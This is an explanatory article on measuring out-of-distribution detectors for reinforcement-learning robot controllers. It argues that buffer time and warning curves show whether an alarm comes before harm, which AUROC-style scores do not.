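# Warning time as a measure of out-of-distribution detectors for reinforcement-learning controllers

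## What does an out-of-distribution detector do for a learned controller?

A learned controller is a program that chooses actions for a machine, such as a robot arm, and that learned to do so by trial and error instead of from an engineer's rules. It can fail when conditions differ from those in its training, often without any outward sign. An out-of-distribution detector is a second program that runs alongside the controller and raises an alarm when current conditions differ too much from those in training. A fallback then takes over, sometimes simply by stopping the machine.

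The alarm helps only if it comes while the fallback can still change the outcome. In *Can you trust your Agent?* (2024), Haider, Roscher and colleagues therefore proposed judging detectors by the time between the alarm and the harm, which they call buffer time. They worked with a simulated robot arm that picks up a box from a table and carries it to a target.

### From training to a frozen controller

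Reinforcement learning treats a controller and its surroundings as a loop that runs in discrete time steps. At step $t$ the controller observes the state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$. The surroundings then move to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and a single number, the reward, comes back. One run from a starting state to an end point is an episode. The formal name for this set-up is a Markov decision process, and it assumes that the current state holds everything about the past that matters for the future. Training searches for the policy $\pi$ (the field's word for the controller, a function from observations to actions) with the highest expected return:

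$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r(s_k, a_k)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones.

For the robot arm, the observation is a list of 25 numbers that describe the gripper, the box and the goal location, and the action is a list of four numbers. The reward is −1 for every step on which the box is not yet at its goal and 0 once it is there. The training algorithm gets no other guidance, such as how to grip the box. It tries actions, at first badly, and adjusts the parameters of a neural network to favour the actions that brought a higher return. One common method, Q-learning, estimates the return $Q(s,a)$ that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it shifts the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. The controller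 picks the action with the highest estimated value.

Haider and colleagues trained their arm for three million steps, using an algorithm other than Q-learning, until it succeeded about 99 times in 100. They then froze the parameters, so the function from observation to action stays the same whatever happens to the box.

A frozen network computes four output numbers from any 25 input numbers. If the box is twenty times heavier than in training, or a sphere has replaced it, the network still receives 25 numbers and turns them into a movement. It has no output that means "I don't know". As Haider and colleagues write, plain reinforcement-learning algorithms "return an output, no matter which inputs they receive". The movement may even be a good one, since networks do generalise to some conditions beyond their training, but the output has the same form whether the movement is good or senseless.

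### Score, threshold, alarm, fallback

The detector adds the missing signal by computing a novelty score $h_t$ at every time step, with higher scores for more novel steps. One type, the nearest-neighbour detector, keeps the states from a set of undisturbed episodes and measures how far the current state lies from them. This works well when the box is in an extreme corner of the table, but the distance between single states carries no information about how the box moves.

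A dynamics-model detector learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, and uses the size of its prediction error as the score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) builds one from five networks, each of which outputs a mean and a spread for every feature of the next state. The detector draws 200 possible next states from each network, compares all 1,000 with the actual next state, and combines the errors into one score. Using the smallest error worked best in the paper's tests, so one accurate prediction among the 1,000 is enough for the detector to classify the step as familiar.

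The detector compares its score $h_t$ with a threshold $\tau$ to decide whether to raise an alarm. It labels a step out-of-distribution (OOD) if $h_t > \tau$ and in-distribution (ID) otherwise. The 2024 paper prints the inequality in the wrong direction. Its score is a similarity (the negative of a distance), but its equation labels a step ID when the similarity is below the threshold, so as written the most unusual steps would be labeled ID. The 2023 paper prints the inequality correctly.

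Someone has to decide beforehand what the robot does after an alarm, because the alarm alone doesn't change its behavior. The choice depends on the machine. In the box-lifting study, the fallback stops all movement of the arm. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that parks at the roadside. The machine could also hand over to a human supervisor, though this is presumably slower.

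The detector is meant for conditions that nobody foresaw, so designers have no recordings of them to use in choosing $\tau$. With such recordings, they could fairly easily find the threshold that best separates ordinary episodes from disturbed ones, but they could also add the recordings to the training data, and the conditions would stop being OOD. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that their training data contain no OOD samples by definition, so they set the threshold at the mean score of the ID data plus one standard deviation. Haider and colleagues (2024) recorded extra undisturbed episodes and chose $\tau$ so that 99% of that data counted as ID. Such rules limit alarms under familiar conditions but don't establish how often, or how soon, the detector will fire under strange ones.

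### The standard accuracy scores

Most of the literature evaluates a detector as a binary classifier of time steps, with out-of-distribution (OOD) as the positive class and in-distribution (ID) as the negative class. The true-positive rate is the share of OOD steps the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of ID steps it flags.

In an example with ten steps, the five ID steps have novelty scores of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, and the five OOD steps have scores of 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10. With the threshold at 5.5, the detector flags four of the five OOD steps and one of the five ID steps, so the true-positive rate is 0.80 and the false-positive rate is 0.20. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 flags the remaining OOD step but also causes a second false alarm.

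AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate over all thresholds. The area under it equals the probability that an OOD input scores above an ID input, with ties counting one half (*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2026). The example has 25 pairs of one OOD and one ID step. The OOD step with score 4 scores above three ID steps, and the other four OOD steps each score above all five. The OOD step therefore has the higher score in 23 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. Guessing gives 0.50 and perfect separation gives 1.00 (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*).

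FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD steps. With only five OOD steps, that means catching all five, so the threshold has to drop below 4. The ID steps with scores 5 and 6 then also set off the alarm, which makes FPR95 0.40. The same ten scores give an AUROC that looks good and a rather poor FPR95. AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a real detector has to run at one.

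Papers also differ in which class they treat as positive. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) uses OOD, while *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) uses ID, so its false positives are OOD images classified as ID. Swapping the classes and flipping the score's sign leaves AUROC unchanged but can change FPR95. In the example, accepting all five ID steps puts the threshold just above 6, so one in five OOD steps is also accepted and "FPR95" becomes 0.20 instead of 0.40.

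### A changed environment, a failed task and a safety-critical event

All of these scores depend on labels, and it is easy to confuse the three things a label can stand for. A changed environment has conditions that differ from those in training. A failed task means the controller did not do its job, for instance that the box never reached the target. A safety-critical event is the harm itself, which Haider and colleagues defined for the robot arm as the box dropping to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm. They ran the frozen controller for 100 episodes in the original environment and 100 in each of five altered ones.

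| Environment | Change | Task succeeded | Task failed | Episodes with a safety-critical event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| Big box | twice the size in each dimension | 14 | 86 | 52 |
| Heavy box | 20 times the weight | 82 | 18 | 30 |
| Sphere | sphere in place of the box | 56 | 44 | 36 |
| Box position | box starts near the table's edges | 89 | 11 | 12 |
| Moving box | box moves at constant speed | 44 | 56 | 68 |

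With the box near the edges, conditions differed from training, but the arm still finished 89 of 100 episodes. With the heavy box, the arm had 18 failures and 30 critical drops, so in at least 12 episodes it dropped the box and still completed the task, presumably by picking it up again. With the big box, it had 86 failures and 52 critical drops, so in at least 34 episodes it failed without a critical drop. The arm also failed once when nothing had been changed.

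No critical drop occurred in 100 episodes in the original environment, but the true rate there could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). Haider and colleagues also note that a controller can face unfamiliar situations even when the environment has not changed. It may have explored too little during training, so that rare states are new to it, or it may have learned too little from the states it did encounter.

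The distinction affects what counts as a good detector. In the 2023 tests by Haider and colleagues, severe disturbances to Cartpole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, reduced the controller's reward by only about 2%, because the controller countered them. The dynamics-model detector still reached an AUROC of 0.96, so it detected the change very well. But AUROC does not measure whether anyone would want the detector to interrupt a controller that was coping.

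### Four instants on one line

Suppose, as an invented case, that the arm is carrying the box when one of its motors loses power.

```
step   0        10            18         25              40
       |--------|-------------|----------|---------------|
       episode  disturbance   first      last step at    safety-
       starts   starts        alarm      which the       critical


fallback        event


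still helps
```

The arm's motor weakens at step 10, and the novelty score first passes the threshold at step 18, raising an alarm. The fallback, stopping the arm, can keep the box from falling until step 25. After that, the box will fall whatever the arm does, and it hits the floor at step 40. The buffer time, counted from the first alarm to the box hitting the floor, is 22 steps, but the fallback can prevent the fall only in the first seven.

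Each instant depends on something different. The start of the disturbance depends on the surroundings, and it may not show in the observations at first. Weight is not among the arm's 25 observed numbers, so a heavy box can look ordinary until the gripper tries to lift it. The first alarm depends on the detector and its threshold. The last useful step depends on the fallback, and it might come after step 25 if a second controller lowered the box gently. The event depends on what the designers count as harm, here a drop of 10 cm.

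Before 2024, researchers mostly evaluated detectors by how well they noticed the disturbance. Nasvytis and colleagues credit the first practical method to Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019), who trained a Q-learning controller to cross a small grid from left to right and then mirrored the task. Their novelty score was the disagreement among ten outputs of the value network. It stayed higher in the mirrored grid throughout training, whereas scores based on dropout (randomly switching off neurons) did not reliably separate the two grids. They compared average uncertainty levels and did not measure timing. Two benchmarks followed in 2021. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (*Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) altered the physics of two balancing tasks, corrupted the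 images of the video game Pong, and reported AUROC. Danesh and Fern (*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, 2021) switched on wind, altered gravity or faulty sensors at a random step in seven simulated tasks, and measured the delay from that step to the alarm as well as AUROC and false alarms. They left out disturbances that wrecked the controller at once, because they wanted to test detection before "disasters", but they did not time the disasters. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) also considers latency alongside accuracy. Like Danesh and Fern, Haider and colleagues started disturbances at random steps in their 2023 dynamics-model study, but they scored the results by AUROC and by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of OOD steps caught. None of these studies recorded how many steps remained between an alarm and a harmful event.

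## Why can a detector with high accuracy scores still fail to protect?

Haider and colleagues evaluated three detectors on the same robot-arm episodes, using both standard accuracy scores and alarm times. The detectors had nearly equal accuracy scores, but when a sphere replaced the box, two of them often raised the alarm only after the drop. This discrepancy arises partly from how each detector computes its novelty score and partly from what the accuracy scores measure.

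### The test episodes

The arm has seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. During training, only the box's starting position and the goal location changed between episodes. The box's weight, the joint friction and everything else stayed the same, so nothing in training favoured a grip that would also hold a heavier box.

The team recorded 100 undisturbed episodes as reference data for the detectors, then introduced the five disturbances, including a box that slides at 0.25 metres per second. The paper concedes that a disturbance is no longer unforeseen once somebody has programmed it into a simulator, but there is no way to test on conditions that nobody has thought of.

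The 82 successes and 30 critical drops with the heavy box already showed that finishing the task is different from staying safe. This is even clearer from the average returns, which were similar for the heavy box (−19.41) and the box near the table's edges (−20.20), although the heavy box led to more than twice as many critical drops. The reward only counts the steps on which the box is away from its goal. Dropping the box and picking it up again adds such steps, and so does a long reach to the edge of the table.

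### How the three detectors work

Suppose the gripper closes on the heavy box and starts to rise, but the fingers slip off. The three detectors process this moment differently.

The nearest-neighbour detector (S-KNN in the paper) compares the current state $s$ with each stored state $s'$ from the reference episodes:

$$\lVert s - s' \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{25} (s_i - s'_i)^2}$$

The detector calculates the distance between two states by squaring the difference in each of the 25 numbers, adding the squares and taking the square root. The novelty score is high when even the closest stored states are far away. After the slip, the gripper is a few centimetres above a box resting on the table. Every reference episode contains similar states, because the gripper has to approach the box from above. Only the closed fingers are unusual, so the score stays low. The lunar-landing simulation in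 *OOD-RL-Bench* includes an extreme case, in which sensor readings arrive up to ten steps late. Each late reading is a familiar state, so a detector that works on single states finds nothing unusual.

The sequence detector uses an LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network that reads states one after another and carries a memory vector $m$ forward from step to step. It predicts the next $n$ states and uses the prediction error as its score:

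$$h_t = \lVert f_\theta(s_t, m_{t-1}) - s_{t:t+n} \rVert_2$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the trained network and $s_{t:t+n}$ is the stretch of states that actually followed. In the slip, the memory can record that the fingers have just closed around the box. The network then predicts a rising box, and the error grows when the box stays put. But its input leaves out the controller's actions, so it has to predict what the controller will do as well as how the box will respond. In a 2023 study, Haider and colleagues gave an LSTM detector the actions too, and its AUROC under severe disturbances rose in three of four tasks and stayed the same in the fourth. The formula also adds a delay, because the error for step $t$ is complete only when all the predicted steps have taken place.

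The dynamics-model detector (PEDM) receives the action. It predicts one step ahead, and its score is the smallest error among its 1,000 sampled predictions:

$$h_t = \min_{j} \lVert \hat{s}^{(j)}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert_2$$

where $\hat{s}^{(j)}_{t+1}$ is the $j$-th sample. (The 2023 version averages the squared errors over the features of the state instead of taking the root of their sum, which leaves the ranking of steps unchanged.) In the slip, the controller commands an upward movement, the model predicts that the box will rise with the gripper, and one step later the box has not moved. The error appears at once.

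This detector, too, can miss unfamiliar states. A box near the edge of the table obeys the same physics as a box in the middle, so the model may predict its movement well even though the controller has never had to reach that far. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) describes this as a general limit of detectors that model transitions, which miss unfamiliar states where each step remains predictable. The dynamics-model detector is also poor at detecting slow changes. In the 2023 study, its AUROC was only 0.57 when the sensors of the pole-balancing cart drifted, presumably because the readings shifted so little from one step to the next.

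None of the three detectors could raise a justified alarm before the gripper touches the heavy box, because they use the same 25 numbers as the controller, and those numbers don't include the box's weight.

### Nearly equal scores

For the standard evaluation, Haider and colleagues labelled each step as ID if it came from the original environment and OOD if it came from an altered one. They computed AUROC, FPR95 and average precision (AP). Precision is the share of flagged steps that are OOD, and AP averages precision as the threshold drops and the detector flags more of the OOD steps. The test sets contained equal numbers of ID and OOD steps, so guessing would give an AP of about 0.50.

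The table lists the results in the order nearest-neighbour / LSTM / dynamics model.

| Environment | AUROC | FPR95 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big box | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.04 / 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Heavy box | 0.76 / 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.86 / 0.76 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.79 / 0.81 |
| Sphere | 0.97 / 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.23 / 0.14 / 0.08 | 0.98 / 0.97 / 0.98 |
| Box position | 0.83 / 0.73 / 0.77 | 0.76 / 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.86 / 0.75 / 0.77 |
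| Moving box | 0.95 / 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.28 / 0.11 / 0.07 | 0.97 / 0.97 / 0.98 |
| Average | 0.90 / 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.43 / 0.39 / 0.36 | 0.92 / 0.89 / 0.91 |

The detectors' average AUROC scores differ by 0.01. Their FPR95 scores differ a little more, mainly on the sphere and the moving box. Scores vary far more between disturbances than between detectors. All three detectors identify the big box almost perfectly, presumably because it is twice as tall, so its centre rests higher above the table and the position readings show this from the start. With the heavy box, catching 95% of the OOD steps would mean also flagging between 76% and 87% of the ordinary steps, which would make the alarm useless.

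The averages provide little basis for choosing a detector, so someone relying on them might reasonably pick the nearest-neighbour one because it is simple. That detector would be a poor choice for the sphere, even though its AUROC there is 0.97.

### What the labels count

Part of the problem is how steps are labelled. Of the 500 disturbed episodes, 198 contained a critical drop. The other 302 did not, but each of their steps still counts as OOD, and a detector's score falls for every one it fails to flag. Scores based on these labels measure whether a detector can recognise a changed environment. Fraunhofer's *Machine learning* describes this as a shift from the situations an agent can handle to the situations it knows.

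A short calculation gives an idea of how strongly the labels can affect the result. Suppose a share $f$ of the OOD steps scores above every ID step, and the scores of the remaining OOD steps are distributed just like those of ID steps. The first group wins all its comparisons and the second wins half, so

$$\text{AUROC} = f + \frac{1-f}{2} = \frac{1+f}{2}$$

The returns in the robot-arm test imply that episodes last about 50 steps. With the heavy box, the average return of −19.41 means that the box was away from its goal for about 19 steps and at its goal for the other 30 or so. A box held still at its goal probably looks much the same whether it is heavy or light. If those 30 steps were indistinguishable from ordinary ones, $f$ could not exceed about 0.4, and even a flawless detector would get an AUROC of about 0.70. The measured values of 0.76 to 0.78 suggest that some of these steps were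 distinguishable. Still, the low scores on the heavy box may be due as much to the labels as to the detectors.

The labels can also make a detector look better than it is. Once the box has fallen to the floor, where it never lay in training, the nearest-neighbour distance is likely to be large on every remaining step. These steps are easy to flag and count as much as any others toward the detector's score, even though a warning can no longer prevent the fall.

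### Equal AUROC, different alarm

AUROC compares pairs of steps, one OOD and one ID, regardless of where each step occurs in its episode. Shuffling all the steps of all the episodes would leave AUROC, AP and FPR95 unchanged, but it would change when the first alarm occurs.

Take one disturbed episode of ten steps in which the box hits the floor at step 6. Two detectors give it these novelty scores:

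| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (drop) | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Detector B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In an undisturbed episode of ten steps, both detectors give nine steps a score of 1 and one step a score of 3. Pairing every OOD step with every ID step gives 100 pairs. The four OOD steps with a score of 8 are above the ID step in all 40 of their pairs. The six with a score of 2 are above the nine ID steps with a score of 1, which adds 54 pairs. Both detectors therefore have an AUROC of 0.94. They also have the same AP, and both have an FPR95 of 0.10.

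With the threshold at 5, neither detector raises a false alarm. Detector A fires at step 3, three steps before the box drops, while detector B fires at step 7, when the box is already on the floor.

The two patterns are invented but plausible. A dynamics model could behave like detector A, because its predictions fail while the box is slipping and falling and become accurate again when the box lies still. A nearest-neighbour detector could behave like detector B if every state up to the drop resembled a state in its reference data.

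A late detector can even have a higher AUROC than an early one. Suppose an episode has 50 steps and the drop comes at step 20. One detector flags only the 30 steps after the drop. By the formula above, with $f = 0.6$, its AUROC is 0.80. Another flags only steps 11 to 15, when the grip begins to fail, and gets 0.55, but it could have given a fallback nine steps to act before the drop. Its later scores would hardly matter in operation, because the first alarm hands control to the fallback and the rest of the episode would then differ from the recorded one.

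Researchers have found the same problem in time-series anomaly detection. Cerqueira (2020), in *Early Anomaly Detection in Time Series*, objects to using precision, recall and F1 for predicting critical health episodes because they ignore the order of observations and the value of a timely decision. Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, made timing a formal requirement. If two detectors raise equally many alarms and flag equally many steps, a metric should give a higher score to the one that fires earlier within the anomaly. They checked 37 metrics against this and eight other requirements, and none met all nine. Precision, recall and F1 fail the timing requirement because they only count steps. The study left out metrics computed directly on detector scores, such as AUROC, but AUROC is built from the same kind of counts,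 taken at every threshold, and it fails the timing requirement in the ten-step example too.

Timing can also inflate AUROC. Some novelty scores rise towards the end of an episode even when nothing is wrong, and if the OOD steps all come late, this rise looks like detection. Mittag and colleagues report that one detector's AUROC in *OOD-RL-Bench* fell from 0.90 to 0.54 after a correction for this. The robot-arm evaluation should be less affected because its ID and OOD steps both come from whole episodes.

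### Thresholds that nobody would use

Haider and colleagues set their threshold so that about 1% of undisturbed steps would raise an alarm. AUROC is the area under a curve that covers all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, so the part at or below 1% can add at most 0.01 to the score. In principle, a detector could flag no OOD steps at the chosen threshold and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

Real detectors are rarely that extreme, but one with a high AUROC can still miss many unfamiliar inputs at a given threshold. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested a detector for an image classifier trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. Its AUROC was 0.90 on pictures of house numbers, the same as the average for two of the robot-arm detectors. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the familiar images,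 it missed 51% of the house numbers. A second detector, with an AUROC of 0.99 on the same pictures, missed 5%.

They also point out that benchmarks often set a new threshold for each kind of OOD data. FPR95 does this by choosing the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD steps of each kind, so the heavy-box and sphere figures in the robot-arm table use different thresholds. A robot in operation cannot change its threshold to suit a disturbance it has not yet detected.

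Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a different summary score that rewards a wide gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A wide gap makes the exact choice of threshold matter less. But this score also pools its inputs without regard to order, so it doesn't measure timing. Detectors A and B in the ten-step example would tie on it as well.

### Where AUROC remains useful

AUROC is still convenient for comparing designs during development. A distance between states and a prediction error have different units, but AUROC depends only on how well each one ranks the steps, so they can be compared without a common scale. It also doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, so two laboratories' results won't differ because they chose different thresholds.

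Haider and colleagues (2023) used AUROC well to compare several ways of turning the networks' predictions into a novelty score. One was the spread of the sampled predictions, which was expected to grow because the networks would disagree about unfamiliar conditions. On the pole-balancing task, the spread gave an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing, while the smallest prediction error gave 0.96 with the same networks. The team suspected that the networks often made similar wrong predictions with high confidence, which would make the spread an unreliable sign of novelty. Such a large difference on the same data left little reason to develop the spread score further.

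A low AUROC can also be desirable, because a change that the controller copes with needs no alarm. When the team changed masses and actions by only 1%, or applied weak forces, the controller's reward fell by at most 1% and the dynamics-model detector's AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.58. In a separate test, the team pushed a simulated reaching arm with increasing force, and the AUROC rose as the reward fell.

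The score can also give a first idea of which detector suits which disturbance. On the box-position episodes, the nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.83, against 0.73 and 0.77 for the others, and it also led on alarm times. On the sphere episodes, however, detectors with nearly equal scores had different alarm times. Haider and colleagues (2024) therefore treat the standard scores as a way to compare detectors "on an abstract level", with limited insight into safety.

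Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend reporting results at a fixed threshold next to any summary score. The threshold should be the same for all disturbances, and designers should choose it without looking at the test data. The robot-arm threshold meets both conditions because it was set on undisturbed episodes alone. With this threshold, each disturbed episode has either a first alarm or none, and designers can compare the time step of a first alarm with that of the drop.

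## How is buffer time measured, and why does a late alarm count as a miss?

Haider and colleagues define buffer time as the time step $t_c$ of the safety-critical event minus the time step $t_d$ of the alarm:

$$t_b = t_c - t_d$$

In the earlier example of the weakening motor, the buffer was 22 steps. An alarm three steps after the drop would have given a buffer of −3. If no alarm comes, the buffer has no value. The result therefore depends on which steps researchers log as the alarm and the event, and on how they treat events without an alarm.

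### Recording the alarm and the event

After fixing the threshold on undisturbed episodes, the designers run the controller under each disturbance with the detector on and the fallback off. A working fallback would prevent some of the drops, leaving no event to count back from in those episodes. Without a fallback, the detector also can't affect the arm, so several detectors can score the same recordings. Any difference in their buffer times then comes from the detectors, not from chance differences between episodes.

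A detector may flag many steps in one episode. The log should record the step at which the fallback would have received the first alarm, because that alarm is the one that would hand over control. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only once its score has stayed above the threshold for a fixed number of consecutive frames, so one noisy frame is not enough to trigger it. If that number is three, and the score first passes the threshold at step 18 and stays there, the alarm should be logged at step 20. Likewise, if the LSTM detector predicts five steps ahead, an alarm based on its score for step 18 should be logged at step 23.

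Computing time also uses up buffer on a real machine, because the arm keeps moving while the detector calculates, whereas a simulator can wait. *RoboMonitor* (2026), which presents a monitor for sorting and packing robots, reports a computing time of about 180 to 200 milliseconds per observation window. A controller that acts ten times a second would take about two steps in that time.

The event must be defined just as exactly, because an arm can drop the heavy box, pick it up and drop it again. Buffer time should run to the first drop, since that is the harm the alarm was supposed to prevent. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* instead sets failure onset at the last drop, or at the step by which a fixed share of successful episodes had reached the stage that the failed episode never reaches, whichever is earlier. That suits its purpose of labeling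 training frames from the point after which the episode never recovers. The last drop would be too lenient an end point for buffer time. If the box falls at steps 20 and 40 and the alarm comes at step 30, the buffer is −10 steps when measured to the first drop but +10 when measured to the last.

Some failures have no moment of harm. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested alarms for simulated robot arms, and all 262 failed episodes ended because they ran out of time at step 220. In one set of tests, a monitor that checks for a stalled arm raised its alarms in failed episodes at step 133 on average, 87 steps before the end. Calling those 87 steps a buffer would be misleading, because they depend on the time limit. A limit of 300 steps would add 80 steps to the gap without any improvement in the monitor. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, likewise treats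 the time from alarm to failure as meaningful only when a study identifies both events.

### Warned, late and silent

An event counts as warned if the first alarm came before it, late if the first alarm came after it, and silent if the episode had no alarm.

An alarm raised on the same step as the event has a buffer of zero and, by convention, counts as late. In a simulator, the controller observes a state and acts, and the action leads to the next state. If the drop is recorded at the step where the box has landed, a detector that reads that step's state raises its alarm after the drop has happened.

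In some logs, the event is recorded at the step of the action that caused it. An alarm on that step could then come just before the action, and a very fast fallback might still replace the action. Moving the event one step later in such a log restores the rule that a buffer of zero is too late. In the caption under their buffer-time results, Haider and colleagues count alarms after the event as "not detected" but do not mention alarms on the same step as the event. When they later searched for the last step at which stopping the arm would help, they started one step before the event, so a buffer of zero could never be enough.

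### The warning curve

The buffers of all events together form a curve. For each number of steps $b$, it gives the share of events with at least that much warning:

$$W(b) = \frac{\text{number of events with } t_b \geq b}{\text{number of all events}}, \qquad b \geq 1$$

Events with a late alarm or no alarm count in the denominator but not the numerator. $W(1)$ is the share of events with any warning, and the curve falls as $b$ grows. If a fallback needed ten steps in every case, $W(10)$ would be the share of events for which the alarm came soon enough. In practice the number of steps needed differs from event to event, but the curve is useful before anyone has chosen a fallback.

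Each disturbance should have its own curve, because a pooled curve would mostly reflect how often each disturbance led to a drop, which depends on which disturbances the researchers chose. In the robot-arm tests, the moving box alone accounted for about a third of the critical drops.

### Ten events and two detectors

In this invented example, two detectors score the same ten drops, with these buffer times in steps:

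| Event | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 22 | 18 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 | −2 | −5 | no alarm |
| Detector B | 25 | 23 | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm |

Among the events with a warning, detector B has a mean buffer of 24 steps and detector A only 12.1. But detector B gives a warning for two events in ten, and detector A for seven. The curves make this visible:

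| Buffer of at least | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps | 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Detector B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Detector A does better for any fallback that needs 15 steps or fewer. The two perform equally well from 16 to 18 steps, and detector B does better from 19 to 25. The mean buffer doesn't identify the fallbacks for which detector B would be the better choice.

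The mean buffer is misleading because it excludes events without a timely alarm, so it can rise when a detector gets worse. If detector A gave no alarm for events 5, 6 and 7, its mean buffer would rise from 12.1 to 16.75 steps, while the number of events with a timely alarm would fall from seven to four.

One remedy is to enter zero for every event with a late alarm or no alarm. The means are then 8.5 steps for detector A and 4.8 for detector B, which equal the sum $W(1) + W(2) + W(3) + \dots$, or the area under each curve. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) similarly averages the time of the first alarm over all failed runs, but as a fraction of each run's length, and enters one, the worst possible value, for a failure without an alarm. A monitor that fired a tenth of the way through one failed run and missed nine others would score 0.91, compared with 0.10 if the average included only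 the failure it detected.

The same problem affects shares. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues report a "timely" rate, the share of alarmed failures in which the alarm came no later than the last checkpoint where an intervention could still work. Failures without an alarm are not in the denominator. If the drop itself served as the deadline in the ten-event example, detector B would have a timely rate of 100% (two out of two) and detector A 78% (seven out of nine), which reverses their order under $W(1)$. In the study's tests with one of its two controllers, the stalled-arm monitor raised no alarm in 48% of failures, so its timely rate left out nearly half of them. The study does include these failures in a separate cost-benefit calculation.

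### Why a late alarm is a miss

A late alarm counts as a miss because the fallback does nothing before the alarm, and by then the box is already on the floor. Designers cite a detection rate to support the claim that the detector and its fallback together will reduce the number of drops. If late alarms counted as detections, detector A would catch nine events in ten instead of seven, and a reader who saw a detection rate of 90% would expect a perfect fallback to leave one drop in ten rather than the actual three.

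Late alarms are also easy to produce. A pressure mat on the floor could fire after every drop. If late alarms counted, the mat would have a perfect detection rate without preventing anything.

A stricter rule would also reject some of the warned events, because an alarm one step before impact is probably useless too. *PREFAIL* (2026), which deals with robots that move parts lying loosely on a carrier, criticises existing datasets for not giving the latest time at which an intervention would have worked. Without that time, it is unclear whether anyone could have prevented a detected failure. $W(1)$ is therefore only an upper limit on the share of drops that an alarm could help prevent.

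### What a late alarm is still good for

An objection to counting a late alarm as a miss is that it can still limit further harm. If the arm would otherwise pick up the heavy box and drop it again, stopping after the first drop prevents the second. For a controller that doses insulin, the designers might define the event as blood sugar falling below a limit. Harm can continue for as long as blood sugar stays below that limit, and a late alarm could shorten that time. Even when no further harm is possible in the episode, an alarm may lead an engineer to examine it and find a fault that would otherwise cause another such event.

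There is good evidence that alarms during or after a failure can be useful. In a packing task on a real robot, *RoboMonitor* reports that its monitor detected 15 of 18 failure events and that 13 of the 15 attempted recoveries succeeded. The robot completed 35 of 40 trials. In a simulated sorting task, the monitor detected 11 of 12 failure events, and the robot recovered from all 11. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents another monitor, Sentinel, and says it aims to detect failures as they occur rather than predict them.

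The packing results show that the robot could often recover from a failure, as it did in 13 of 18 cases. That is enough if a failure only causes a delay. The results don't show how many of the 18 failures an earlier alarm could have prevented. If the robot had broken something in each failure, the 13 recoveries would have let it continue the job, but the objects would still have been broken.

The best answer to the objection is to report late alarms separately, as evidence for mitigation. The entry for detector A would then list seven events with a warning beforehand, two with late alarms (by two and five steps) and one with no alarm. A claim about mitigation also needs evidence of what further harm tends to follow the event and how much of it the response avoids.

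If the further harm is a separate event, designers can give it its own buffer time. Suppose the box falls at step 20, the alarm comes at step 25 and the box falls again at step 40. The alarm has a buffer of −5 steps for the first fall and +15 for the second. The designers have to define the second event before they look at the data. Otherwise they could count almost any late alarm as early by picking an event that came after it.

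Separating late alarms from absent ones also helps in fixing a detector. Haider and colleagues put alarms that come after the event into a "not detected" bar in their figure, which is right for counting misses. But an alarm two steps late might come in time with a slightly lower threshold or a faster computer. If the detector raises no alarm during the episode, the observations may not contain the information it needs, and a small threshold change is less likely to help.

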